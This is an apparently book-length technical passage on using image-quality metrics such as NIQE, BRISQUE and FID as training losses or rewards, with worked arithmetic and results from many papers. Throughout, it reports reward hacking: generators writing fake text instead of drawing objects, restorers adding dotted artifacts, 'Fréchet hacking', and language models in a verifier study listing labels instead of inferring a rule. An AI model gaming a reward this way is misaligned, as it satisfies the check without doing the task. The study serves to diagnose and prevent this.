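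1. Replace each pixel's brightness I with (I − μ)/(σ + 1), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in a window of 7 by 7 pixels around it. The added 1 prevents division by zero.
2. Cut the picture into patches and keep those with enough local contrast.
3. In each patch, fit a curve proportional to exp(−(|v|/β)^α) to the normalized values v. The number β sets the width of the curve and α sets its shape. An α of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and an α of 1 gives a sharper peak with longer tails.
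4. Multiply each normalized value by its neighbor's and fit a similar, lopsided curve to the products. These curves describe how adjacent pixels are related.
5. Calculate the mean m and the covariance S of all the fitted numbers across the patches. The covariance records how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together.
6. Compare m and S with the values m₀ and S₀ from a collection of undistorted photographs:

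NIQE = √[ (m − m₀)ᵀ ((S + S₀)/2)⁻¹ (m − m₀) ]

A lower score is better. The normalization in step 1 gives the same difference in brightness more weight where people would notice it more. If a pixel is 10 levels brighter than its surroundings, its normalized value is 10/(4 + 1), or 2, in a smooth sky where σ is 4, and 10/(39 + 1), or 0.25, in foliage where σ is 39.

The final distance is easiest to follow with one fitted number instead of the usual 36. Suppose α averages 2.0 in the photographs, with a variance of 0.09, and 1.4 in a blurred picture, with a variance of 0.07. The average variance is 0.08, so the distance is 0.6/√0.08, or 2.1. For a sharper picture with an average α of 1.9 and the same variance as the blurred one, the distance would be 0.35.

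Later versions of NIQE apply the same idea to different image features. According to *Opinion-Unaware Blind Image Quality Assessment using Multi-Scale Deep Feature Statistics* (2024), one successor, IL-NIQE, adds color, gradients and frequency content. That paper's own score, MDFS, computes its statistics from the internal features of a trained network.

### BRISQUE and human ratings

BRISQUE, a slightly older score, starts from similar fitted curves but passes the fitted numbers to a regressor instead of measuring a distance from good photographs. The regressor is a function trained to predict the ratings that people gave to distorted photographs, so BRISQUE is partly learned. It computes its measurements by a fixed rule but learns from those ratings how much each one counts.

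The ratings seem to add little for familiar kinds of damage. In *Quality Map Fusion for Adversarial Learning*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) list how well both scores rank damaged photographs from TID2008, a standard test set made from 25 originals. Across 13 kinds of damage, the rank correlation with human ratings ranges from 0.79 to 0.96 for NIQE and from 0.81 to 0.94 for BRISQUE. NIQE's correlation is higher on six kinds, lower on six and equal on one.

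Each of these correlations covers one kind of damage, such as blur or compression, at several strengths. Image generators often make other kinds of errors, such as giving a person three arms, and the image may still look sharp and the skin natural.

### What a picture shows

NIQE scores an image using the mean and covariance of its patch features, which don't depend on where the patches are. Shuffling a portrait's patches would therefore change the score only slightly, because of the new seams. BRISQUE pools its measurements over the whole image and has the same weakness, so neither score can reliably detect a sixth finger or an eye in the wrong place.

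Neither score uses the prompt, so a sharp photograph of two cats gets the same score whether the user asked for two cats, five cats or a lighthouse. NIQE can also penalize a flat cartoon, a line drawing or a deliberately soft background that the user asked for, because it measures the distance from ordinary photographs.

A developer can add a frozen network that recognizes what a picture shows, but the generator may exploit that network. Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describe each picture, and they rewarded the generator for similarity between the description and the prompt. Pictures for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" became much more faithful to the prompt, though nearly all of them turned cartoon-like. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling that number in the picture instead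 of drawing the right number, as in a picture of eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator when an object detector found strawberries in its images of a bowl of fruit. The bowls filled with more and more strawberries during training because the reward had no upper limit. They also rewarded a generator when a standard image classifier labeled its images of other animals as cats. The generator kept the shape of a mouse or a bear but gave it cat-like fur, which was enough to get the "cat" label.

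### Quality scores as training losses

Image restoration seems a safer use for these scores because the input already determines most of the content. A restoration network might remove noise from a photograph or enlarge a small one (super-resolution). Developers usually train such networks by gradient descent on a loss, a number that training is meant to lower. *Image Super-Resolution using Explicit Perceptual Loss* used NIQE as part of the loss. Osahor and Nasrabadi used NIQE's distance less directly, to regulate the network that scored their generator's pictures during training.

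In super-resolution, the small picture lacks the fine detail of the large original, so the network has to invent some. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original then penalizes convincing detail that differs from the original's. In *OARS* (2026), PSNR, which is based on squared pixel error, matched people's judgments of the quality of enlarged pictures from generative models only 41.7% of the time. CLIP-IQA+, which needs no original, matched them 72.5% of the time.

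Accurate quality scores, like some coherence scorers, can make poor losses. Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) found this with seven reference-free scores in *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?* All seven are neural networks, and most learned from human ratings, so they are closer to reward models than to NIQE. The researchers first trained three video upscalers of different designs to match the original frames pixel by pixel. They then continued training with the same pixel loss plus a small contribution from one of the scores, and tested the results on 165 short videos.

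| Score added to the loss | Visible effect |
|---|---|
| DBCNN, NIMA, MDTVSFA or MANIQA | Colored dots |
| HyperIQA | Blur |
| PaQ-2-PiQ or CLIP-IQA | No artificial patterns |

Most scores improved when they were part of the loss, with the HyperIQA score improving by 83%. But LPIPS and PieAPP, two learned measures that compare a picture with its original, worsened by up to 111%. One upscaler trained with MANIQA in its loss drew green dotted edges and small shapes that looked like eyes. Kashkarov and colleagues suspect that PaQ-2-PiQ did no damage only because they gave it a very small weight.

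They compare the dots to adversarial attacks, in which someone changes a picture slightly to fool a network. Gradient training works similarly, because it follows whatever change to the pixels raises the score fastest. Keeping the pixel loss didn't prevent the dots. PSNR and SSIM, the two classic measures for this task, hardly changed when the dots appeared, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

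Adding LPIPS to the loss reduced the patterns for every score except NIMA, and LPIPS and PieAPP no longer got worse. But LPIPS needs the original frame, and the main advantage of a reference-free score is that it doesn't. Kashkarov and colleagues conclude that using these scores as losses is "not fully justified". They had no human raters and based their conclusion about visible damage on their own inspection.

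An earlier paper, *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017), had more success with NIMA. It combined NIMA with a loss that penalized differences from a target picture, and reports better detail, tone and color. The network adjusted the lighting, color and contrast of photographs and didn't have to invent missing detail, which may have made artificial patterns less likely.

### Measures that use a reference

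A reference doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation by itself. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) first tested 17 measures that compare a picture with its original. They started from random noise or a compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted the pixels directly to improve the score. If the measure is good, this should recover the original. For many of the 17, the score improved greatly but the picture ended up looking worse than the compressed copy.

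They attribute this to lost information. Such a measure compares only a smaller set of features from each picture, so many different pictures can match the original perfectly. By this reasoning, NIQE should be easy to exploit, because it reduces the 262,144 pixels of a 512-by-512 picture to about 700 numbers, the means and covariances of its 36 fitted values.

Ding and colleagues then trained 44 networks, using each of 11 of the measures for four tasks (removing noise, removing blur, super-resolution and compression). In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a measure scored best on that measure, the same pattern as with captions and BLEU. Networks trained on different measures tended to produce different kinds of faults.

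| What the measure compares | Typical fault |
|---|---|
| Pixels or simple local structure (mean absolute error, MS-SSIM, NLPD) | Blur |
| Mostly edges (FSIM, VSI, GMSD) | Ripples beside edges |
| Simple statistics of filtered pictures (MAD) | White dots |
| Information kept from the original (VIF) | Too much contrast |

A pixel comparison favors blur because, when several sharp pictures are possible, their average has the lowest expected error, and that average is blurry.

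Twenty-five people compared the networks' outputs in 4,400 pairs, with the original image shown between the two. They preferred the networks trained on mean absolute error and MS-SSIM for removing noise. For the other three tasks, they preferred those trained on LPIPS and DISTS, which compare the features a trained network extracts from each image. Mean absolute error, which averages the pixel differences, beat many far more elaborate measures.

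MS-SSIM predicts human ratings in the standard test sets far better than mean absolute error does, but people saw no significant difference between the networks trained on the two measures in any of the four tasks. As with BLEU on chat prompts, agreement with human ratings didn't reliably predict which measure was better to train on.

### Restricting the pictures a model can make

A developer can limit what the model can generate instead of improving the score. *IQPFR* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) did this for face restoration, which turns a blurred or damaged portrait into a clear one. *Beyond Ground-Truth* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other tasks, including improving dark and underwater photographs.

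Both papers begin by criticizing the reference images. The clear photographs used as training targets vary in quality, and a network that learns to reproduce them ends up near their average. Using quality scores might improve the results, but the researchers accept that directly maximizing such a score leads to unrealistic pictures, so their method works in two stages.

1. A network learns to compress good photographs and rebuild them. It describes each picture as a grid of 16 by 16 cells and fills each cell with one of 1,024 stored entries, called a codebook. A second codebook learns only from the best photographs.
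2. A restorer learns to choose entries for a damaged picture, while the codebooks and the part that rebuilds the picture stay fixed. The loss includes the average of several reference-free scores. The restorer also receives a target score as an input, so that a user can ask for the highest quality.

For faces, all the scores come from learned networks. For the other tasks, Xiao and colleagues combine two learned networks with BRISQUE.

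The restorer can't add a colored dot at an arbitrary spot, because it can only combine stored pieces of good photographs. Hu and colleagues argue that limiting the output to a finite set leaves fewer pictures that could fool the score. The set is still enormous, since one codebook alone allows 1,024²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷⁰. They also argue that a network trained to rebuild good faces turns most combinations into something like a face, which probably provides most of the protection.

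The key comparison in both papers is between restorers trained on the quality scores with and without the codebook restriction. The restriction lowered the average score from 0.93 to 0.87, but it made the faces look natural rather than unrealistic. The judgment about appearance is based on a few example pictures, which no outside raters compared.

In the 2025 study, 10 people ranked the outputs of three methods on 60 pictures, and IQPFR averaged 2.42 points out of 3, against 2.05 for the next best. In the 2026 study, 12 people rated restored faces from 0 to 5, and the new system averaged 4.03, against 3.72. Both studies compared complete systems that differ in several ways, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of training on a quality score.

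Xiao and colleagues tested that separately with automatic scores. Adding the quality loss raised one face-quality score from 0.806 to 0.822, but the loss included that score. MDFS, which was not part of the loss, improved only from 18.52 to 18.30. Giving the restorer a target score as an input improved MDFS more, from 20.03 to 18.87.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may inherit the biases of the scores. Hu and colleagues give the example of a score that favors blue eyes, which could lead the restorer to produce them. Averaging several scores reduces this risk only if they don't share a bias. A restored face may also be sharper and more attractive but look like someone else. Hu and colleagues had the originals for one of their test sets, but their main comparison on it lists only reference-free scores, which can't measure whether a face still looks like the right person.

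### Recent reinforcement learning for restoration

Recent reinforcement learning for restoration mostly uses learned scores, and published runs with NIQE alone as the reward are hard to find. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward* (2025) found that the reward fluctuated and training brought no benefit when the reward was the pixel difference from the original, whereas the reward rose steadily when it was a learned quality score. A steady rise is useful, but it shows only that the model can raise the score, as the JPEG runs illustrate.

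Many restoration networks always return the same output for the same input, so a group of outputs would give GRPO no signal. *Real-World Adverse Weather Image Restoration via Dual-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds small random perturbations to make the outputs differ, then reinforces the perturbations that raise the quality score. The method can thus learn from photographs taken in bad weather that have no clear original.

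*IRPO* (2025) rewards images for matching a reference, as measured by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, but also uses an aesthetic score and a rating from 1 to 5 by a model that acts as an expert judge. The reference comparisons preserve the content, and the other two scores reward qualities that pixel comparisons miss.

Reward hacking still occurs with learned scores. *DiffusionReward* (2025) describes two forms in face restoration: heavily stylized faces and the same blemishes repeated across images. *PAST* (2026), a paper on text-to-image generation, calls the problem unresolved.

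One way to limit the harm from optimizing a quality score is to add rewards for properties the score doesn't measure. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes LRPO, a face-restoration method that combines rewards for visual quality and for removing image damage with a reward for preserving the person's identity.

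## Training on the statistics of many images at once

A score computed on one image at a time can't detect when a generator keeps producing the same picture. If every prompt for a dog produces the same flawless photograph of a beagle, each copy gets the top score. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues published in 2017, scores a large set of generated images together, so it can penalize a lack of variety as well as poor quality. For years researchers used FID almost only to compare finished generators, but in 2026 several groups found practical ways to train on it.

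### How FID works

The real images usually come from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The calculation has four steps.

1. Pass each real image through Inception-v3, a frozen network that learned to name the object in a photograph. Record the 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network computes just before its final answer.
2. Calculate the mean μᵣ of these features over all the real images, and their covariance Σᵣ.
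3. Do the same for a set of generated images, usually 50,000, to get μ₉ and Σ₉.
4. Compare the two sets:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^(1/2))

Tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better. If the features in each set followed a bell curve in 2,048 dimensions, FID would be the smallest average squared distance that the generated features would have to move to match the real ones.

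With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μᵣ − μ₉)² + (σᵣ − σ₉)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature averages 5 in real photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Generated set | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-center and too uniform | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Centered but too uniform | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One typical picture, repeated | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Half the pictures at 3, half at 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

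The repeated picture scores worst, although nothing is wrong with it as a picture. The last row shows a weakness of FID. Because FID compares only means and spreads, the set gets a perfect score even though none of its pictures is near the real average.

FID needs statistics of real images but no reference for any prompt. NIQE also compares a mean and a covariance with those of photographs, but it computes them from the patches of one picture, whereas FID can't score a single picture. FID doesn't use the prompts, so a generator that drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt would get the same FID as one that drew them correctly.

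### Why a training batch is too small

A training step usually handles between 64 and about 1,000 images, and FID estimates from so few are very inaccurate. The covariance alone has about 2.1 million separate entries. In a batch of 1,024 images, at least half of the 2,048 directions in feature space show no variation. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020), an early attempt to train on FID directly, quotes the advice of FID's inventors to use more than 2,048 samples for this reason.

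Small samples also make FID too high on average, because chance errors are squared and so can't cancel out. If every feature had a standard deviation of 1, errors in the mean alone would add 2,048/n to the score of a perfect generator, where n is the number of images. That is 2.0 for a batch of 1,024 images and 0.04 for 50,000, and errors in the covariance add more. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports an estimate of about 8.1 from 10,000 images in a test where the true distance was close to zero. The error also differs between generators, and *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) describes two generators of identical design whose ranking reverses as the sample grows. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still treats this bias as a substantial problem.

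FID seemed unusable as a loss, even though its formula is differentiable, because generating 50,000 images at every training step and passing gradients through all of them would take far too much computation.

### FD-loss

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, April 2026) solved this by estimating the distance using a large population of images while passing gradients through only the current batch. The method is called FD-loss, after Fréchet distance, the general name for the formula when the features come from any network. It has two versions.

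The first method keeps a queue of features from recent images. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 new images, and their features replace the oldest 1,024 in the queue. The program computes the distance over the whole queue, which might hold features from 50,000 images, and treats the older features as constants. The gradient passes from the distance through the feature network and the new images into the generator's weights, so it needs no reinforcement learning.

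The second version stores only running averages of the features and of their products, and computes the covariance from them. Each step combines 99.9% of the old average with 0.1% of the new batch's average, so an image's influence halves about every 700 steps. Both versions start from images made by the untuned generator, so they have a usable estimate from the first step.

In the one-feature example, the gradient on each new image depends on the whole population, including the old images. Suppose the population has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, while the real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The smallest change that makes the population match the photographs moves each value x to 5 + 2(x − 4), so a new image at 5 should move to 7 and one at 3 should stay where it is. The gradient pushes each image in proportion to the distance it should move. An image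 that is already typical of the real photographs, such as the one at 5, may therefore have to become less typical because the population lacks variety.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on pMF-B, an image generator that makes each picture in one pass through its network instead of the usual dozens. The generator started with an FID of 3.31.

| Source of the statistics | FID after training |
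|---|---|
| Current batch only | 3.84 |
| Queue of 5,000 | 1.05 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 |
| Running average | 0.81 |

Training on the batch alone made the generator worse, as the arithmetic above suggests. The longest queue did worse than the medium-length one because its oldest features came from a version of the model almost 500 steps old.

With a larger generator, the method reduced the one-pass FID from 2.29 to 0.72. It also converted generators that normally need many passes into one-pass generators. One of these, JiT-L, initially produced little more than noise in a single pass, with an FID of 292. After this training, it scored 0.77 in one pass, better than the 2.59 it had achieved with 50 steps.

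### A better score than real photographs

The 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs, more than twice the best generator's 0.77. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of nine pictures without knowing where they came from. Voters preferred the trained generators to the untrained ones, but they still chose real photographs over even the best generator more often than not.

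An FID below 1.68 therefore means that the pictures' average features and spread, as Inception measures them, are closer to those of the training collection than a fresh sample of photographs would be. It can't mean that the pictures are more realistic than photographs. Inception's features mostly reflect ImageNet's categories. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID substantially without improving the images, by matching how often each category appeared among Inception's top guesses. They also describe a generator whose FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's although people rated its pictures lower.

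To fix this, Yang and colleagues measure the distance in six feature spaces instead of one. Besides Inception, they use five newer networks, including CLIP, DINOv2, MAE and SigLIP2, which were trained in different ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images or matching images with captions. The raw distances aren't comparable, since the validation photographs score 14.19 with DINOv2 and 0.04 with MAE. Yang and colleagues therefore divide each distance by the validation photographs' distance in the same space, then average the six results to get the six-space ratio, which is exactly 1 for the validation photographs.

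The next table shows results for pMF-B trained on different feature spaces. None of these runs trained on CLIP, so the CLIP column is a fairer test than the average.

| Trained on | FID | Six-space ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
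| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 alone made FID worse but greatly improved the CLIP ratio. In Yang and colleagues' sample pictures, objects from the generators trained this way also had better structure than those from the generator with the lowest FID. Combining three networks gave the best results on both ratios, and doing so with a larger generator lowered the six-space ratio to 1.89.

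Training on Inception alone can improve FID while worsening the six-space ratio. For JiT-B, FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 while the six-space ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48, though part of that rise may come from the switch to one pass. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times the normal learning rate. FID still improved from 3.31 to 2.09, but the pictures had unnatural colors and the six-space ratio reached 50.66.

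The six-space ratio still depends on which networks a researcher picks and still compares only means and covariances. It is also a less independent measure when training uses three of the six spaces. Yang and colleagues present it as a more robust automatic measure than FID, not a replacement for human judges.

The choice of reference images matters as much as the choice of network. When Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the statistics of 60,000 stylized pictures made by GPT-4o, its output took on their style. Training on statistics from three million web photographs made the output more photographic.

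### Fréchet hacking and adaptive features

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the exploitation of a fixed feature space "Fréchet hacking". To demonstrate it, they left pMF-B unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found visibly spoiled the images but reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56. It also happened more gradually in ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of a run on JiT-B, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

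Their method keeps FD-loss with its three fixed networks and adds a fourth, which starts as a copy of Inception and changes during training. Training alternates between updating the generator to reduce the distance in all four feature spaces and updating the fourth network to increase the distance in its own space. If the generated images have a flaw that the fixed networks miss, the fourth can learn to detect it.

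The fourth network could make the distance 100 times as large by multiplying all its features by 10, without revealing any new difference. Gao and colleagues prevent this with whitening, which rescales the features so that the real images always have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In the one-feature example, the generated set's mean becomes (4 − 5)/2, or −0.5, and its standard deviation becomes 0.5. The distance is then 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, whatever the original scale.

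The last column below averages the ratios for CLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, which none of the runs trained on.

| Training of JiT-B | FID | Six-space ratio | Three unused spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss, three fixed networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same, with as much computing time as AdvFD | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| Fourth network added but frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
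| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

The second and third rows rule out the simplest explanations, that AdvFD gained from longer training or from an extra network. Longer training with FD-loss made FID worse. The benefit was smaller for pMF generators, and on the largest, the ratio in the unused spaces fell only from 2.69 to 2.50. AdvFD also loses part of the appeal of a hard-coded reward, because the fourth network changes along with the generator, like the network that Laban and colleagues kept retraining to judge the fluency of simplified text.

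*Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the features fixed and changed what the loss trains. Many generators first produce a compressed description of a picture, which a second network, the decoder, turns into pixels. Decoders learn from descriptions of real photographs, which differ somewhat from the ones a generator produces. Training only the decoder with FD-loss cut the six-space ratio by 34% to 60% in 11 models. It also brought further improvement when the generator had already trained on FD-loss.

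Image restoration needs closer guidance than the fixed statistics of a whole collection provide, because the output must match one particular picture. *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss* (2026) therefore uses statistics from the originals of the pictures being restored, so this version requires reference images again.

### From a set score to a reward for each image

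FD-loss needs a gradient through the whole generator. Reinforcement learning doesn't, but it requires an estimate of how much each image contributed to the set's score. Researchers have tried three ways of estimating this.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, generated a set of images, replaced about 1% of them with new ones from the same categories, and recomputed FID. The new images all received the negative of this FID as their reward. After 450 training steps, the SiT generator's FID improved from 8.30 to 5.77, and its distance in DINOv2's feature space, which the reward didn't use, fell from 230 to 165. When they instead trained the same generator on ImageReward, a reward model that scores one picture at a time, FID rose to 34.26, the pictures for each category became nearly alike, and strange rainbow patterns appeared.

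In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026) reward each image by how much FID would worsen without it. To save computation, they ignore how features vary together, which in effect sums the one-feature formula over all 2,048 features. When they tuned the generator LlamaGen-L with a combination of this reward, CLIP and the human-preference score HPS, its FID improved from 4.64 to 3.83. A smaller model's images became more realistic but covered less of the variety in the real photographs.

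FIDgrad, from Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, instead asks how fast FID would fall if the set contained slightly more images like this one. For a single feature with value z, the reward is

r(z) = 2(μᵣ − μ₉)(z − μ₉) + (σᵣ/σ₉ − 1)((z − μ₉)² − σ₉²)

The first part rewards images that move the set's mean toward the real one. The second rewards unusual images when the set is too uniform and typical ones when it is too varied. With the earlier numbers (a mean of 4 and standard deviation of 1 for the generated images, and 5 and 2 for the real ones), an image with a value of 3 gets a reward of −2, one with 5 gets +2 and one with 7 gets +14. The reward keeps growing for more extreme images, so it is safe only if the program updates the set's statistics as the generator changes. Once the two sets' statistics match, every image gets 0.

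Erbach and colleagues used a generator, MAR-B, that fills in a picture patch by patch. They used GRPO to train a small network that chooses which patches to fill next, and didn't train MAR-B itself. The network can also erase patches and have them redone. The last column gives the average ratio in the five feature spaces other than Inception.

| Order of patches | Erasures | FID | Five-space ratio |
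|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 4.09 | 13.69 |
| Learned | 0 | 2.78 | 13.28 |
| Random, with random erasures | 32 | 3.80 | 12.82 |
| Learned, with random erasures | 32 | 2.76 | 12.68 |
| Learned, with learned erasures | 32 | 2.70 | 12.47 |

Learning the order lowered FID by 32% but the five-space ratio by only 3%. Erasing and redoing random patches without any training improved the ratio more. Erbach and colleagues take the improvement in other spaces as a sign that overoptimization doesn't explain the whole gain. That is fair, but most of the fall in FID seems specific to Inception's features.

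### Better pictures, higher FID

FID can also get worse when individual pictures get better. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce sharper pictures with more denoising steps, and those pictures score higher on ImageReward. But FID also rises when the pictures are compared with real images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Making the generator follow its prompts more strictly also raises both scores. Lee and Kim (2026) investigated the cause in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*.

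Lee and Kim's method uses the fact that FID measures how far the features of one set of images must move to match those of another. This movement can be split into perpendicular directions, and the squared distances along them add up to FID. They looked for the directions that contribute most. At 50 denoising steps, FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

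To interpret the main direction, they used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 properties, such as brightness or how crowded a scene is, and checked which properties changed along it. The best match was simplicity of composition, with cluttered scenes of many objects at one end and pictures of a single subject at the other. The direction's reconstruction from these properties was good but not perfect, with a cosine of 0.74 between the two. Stable Diffusion's pictures were simpler than COCO's by about 0.7 standard deviations. When Lee and Kim repeated the analysis with DINOv2's features, simplicity again dominated the main direction.

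When they then raised the number of steps from 15 to 50, the pictures drifted further toward single subjects, and this one direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID. The distance shrank along many minor directions, but not enough to offset the drift. Extra steps lowered FID when some other collections were used as the reference.

The increase in FID therefore reflected a real shift away from COCO, but the shift was in what the pictures showed rather than how well the model had drawn them. A developer who chose the number of steps by FID would get worse pictures, and one who trained a model on FID against COCO would reward it for producing cluttered images.

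## When a fixed function can replace a reward model

A developer could discover that FID against COCO favors clutter before training on it, by examining what the score measures. A fixed function can take the place of a reward model if it meets four conditions:

- The reference or rule captures what matters in the output.
- The score ranks correctly the outputs that the policy will produce during training, not only those that existed beforehand.
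- Outputs for the same prompt get different scores.
- Cheating earns less than doing the task.

Each condition has a test that costs far less than a full training run.

### Checking what the score measures

The simplest test needs a few references and no training. It checks whether a function scores equally good rewordings of an accepted output above versions with one serious error. BLEU fails on the drug warning, where the version without "not" scores 0.61 and a correct paraphrase scores 0.12 even with smoothing. Edit distance fails on the sentence about the dose, where the version with "10 mg" scores above the one with "dosage". But a failure matters only if both outputs could be acceptable or likely in the task. A transcriber has no reason to write "dosage", so for transcription, edit distance only needs to score the exact copy highest.

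Reward functions that don't use a reference need the same test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave each example the right label, so models often skipped the rule and listed the labels. Running the checker on one such list would have exposed the fault.

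### Ranking the outputs that training reaches

A score can be accurate on existing outputs and much less accurate on the policy's own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, treating a stronger reward model's rankings as correct. A reward model trained only on an existing collection of answers ranked 76% of the pairs in that collection correctly, but only 59% of pairs that Pythia had written. One trained only on Pythia's answers ranked 63% of the collection's pairs and 66% of Pythia's correctly. Published accuracy figures for BLEU may likewise overstate its accuracy on the policy's outputs if they were measured on other systems' outputs.

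The policy also changes during training, so a developer would like a guarantee that covers every policy it might become. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a score unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward, and hackable if any policy has a higher average score than another but a lower average true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists each room's true value, then the points the robot gets for cleaning it.

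| True values | Points | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone earns more than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen but are worth less |

Leaving something out is therefore safe only if the omitted parts don't outweigh the parts that count.

These answers assume that the robot always cleans the same rooms. A generative model spreads its probability over many outputs, and then even the points in the second row can mislead. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and bedroom half the time and otherwise does nothing, averaging 1 point and a true value of 1. Another cleans the bedroom and kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing, averaging 0.9 points and a true value of 1.8. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the average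 points but cuts the true value nearly in half.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the policy's probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, a non-constant score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This remains true when considering only policies that already score well. By this standard nearly every practical reward is hackable, including every imperfect reward model, so the theorem can't be used to choose between a fixed reward and a learned one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable score doesn't always lead to hacking.

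*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) that is closer to what a developer needs. It applies to scores that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. Such a score is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. A readability formula can easily be hackable in this sense. Among a model's ordinary answers, a lower Flesch–Kincaid grade may well mean easier reading, but putting a period after every word lowers the grade further and ruins the text.

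A developer can look for such failures by taking the highest-scoring output from sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 samples for the same prompt and having people compare the three. If quality levels off or drops as the number of samples grows, longer training will probably cause the same problem. Training can also produce outputs that don't appear in samples from the starting model, so the developer needs to repeat the comparison with outputs from a short training run.

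### Differences within a group

A reward function that ranks outputs perfectly can still train a model slowly if it gives them almost equal scores. Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over the policy's likely outputs the reward variance. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

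Suppose a model writes four answers, listed here from worst to best. Reward P ranks them correctly, while reward Q swaps the two worst. The last four columns compare two methods. One only subtracts the group's mean reward, and the other, GRPO, also divides by the standard deviation.

| Answer | P | Q | P minus mean | Q minus mean | P in GRPO | Q in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.015 | −0.25 | −1.34 | −0.78 |
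| Poor | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.005 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −1.09 |
| Good | 0.52 | 0.60 | +0.005 | +0.15 | +0.45 | +0.47 |
| Best | 0.53 | 0.90 | +0.015 | +0.45 | +1.34 | +1.41 |

Without the division, Q pushes the model toward the best answer 30 times as strongly as P does, despite Q's mistake. GRPO removes most of that difference, and P is then the better reward because it ranks the answers correctly. But if P's scores were rounded to one decimal place, all four would be 0.5 and GRPO would have no differences to learn from. If chance differences in wording moved P's scores by 0.02, GRPO would magnify those differences too.

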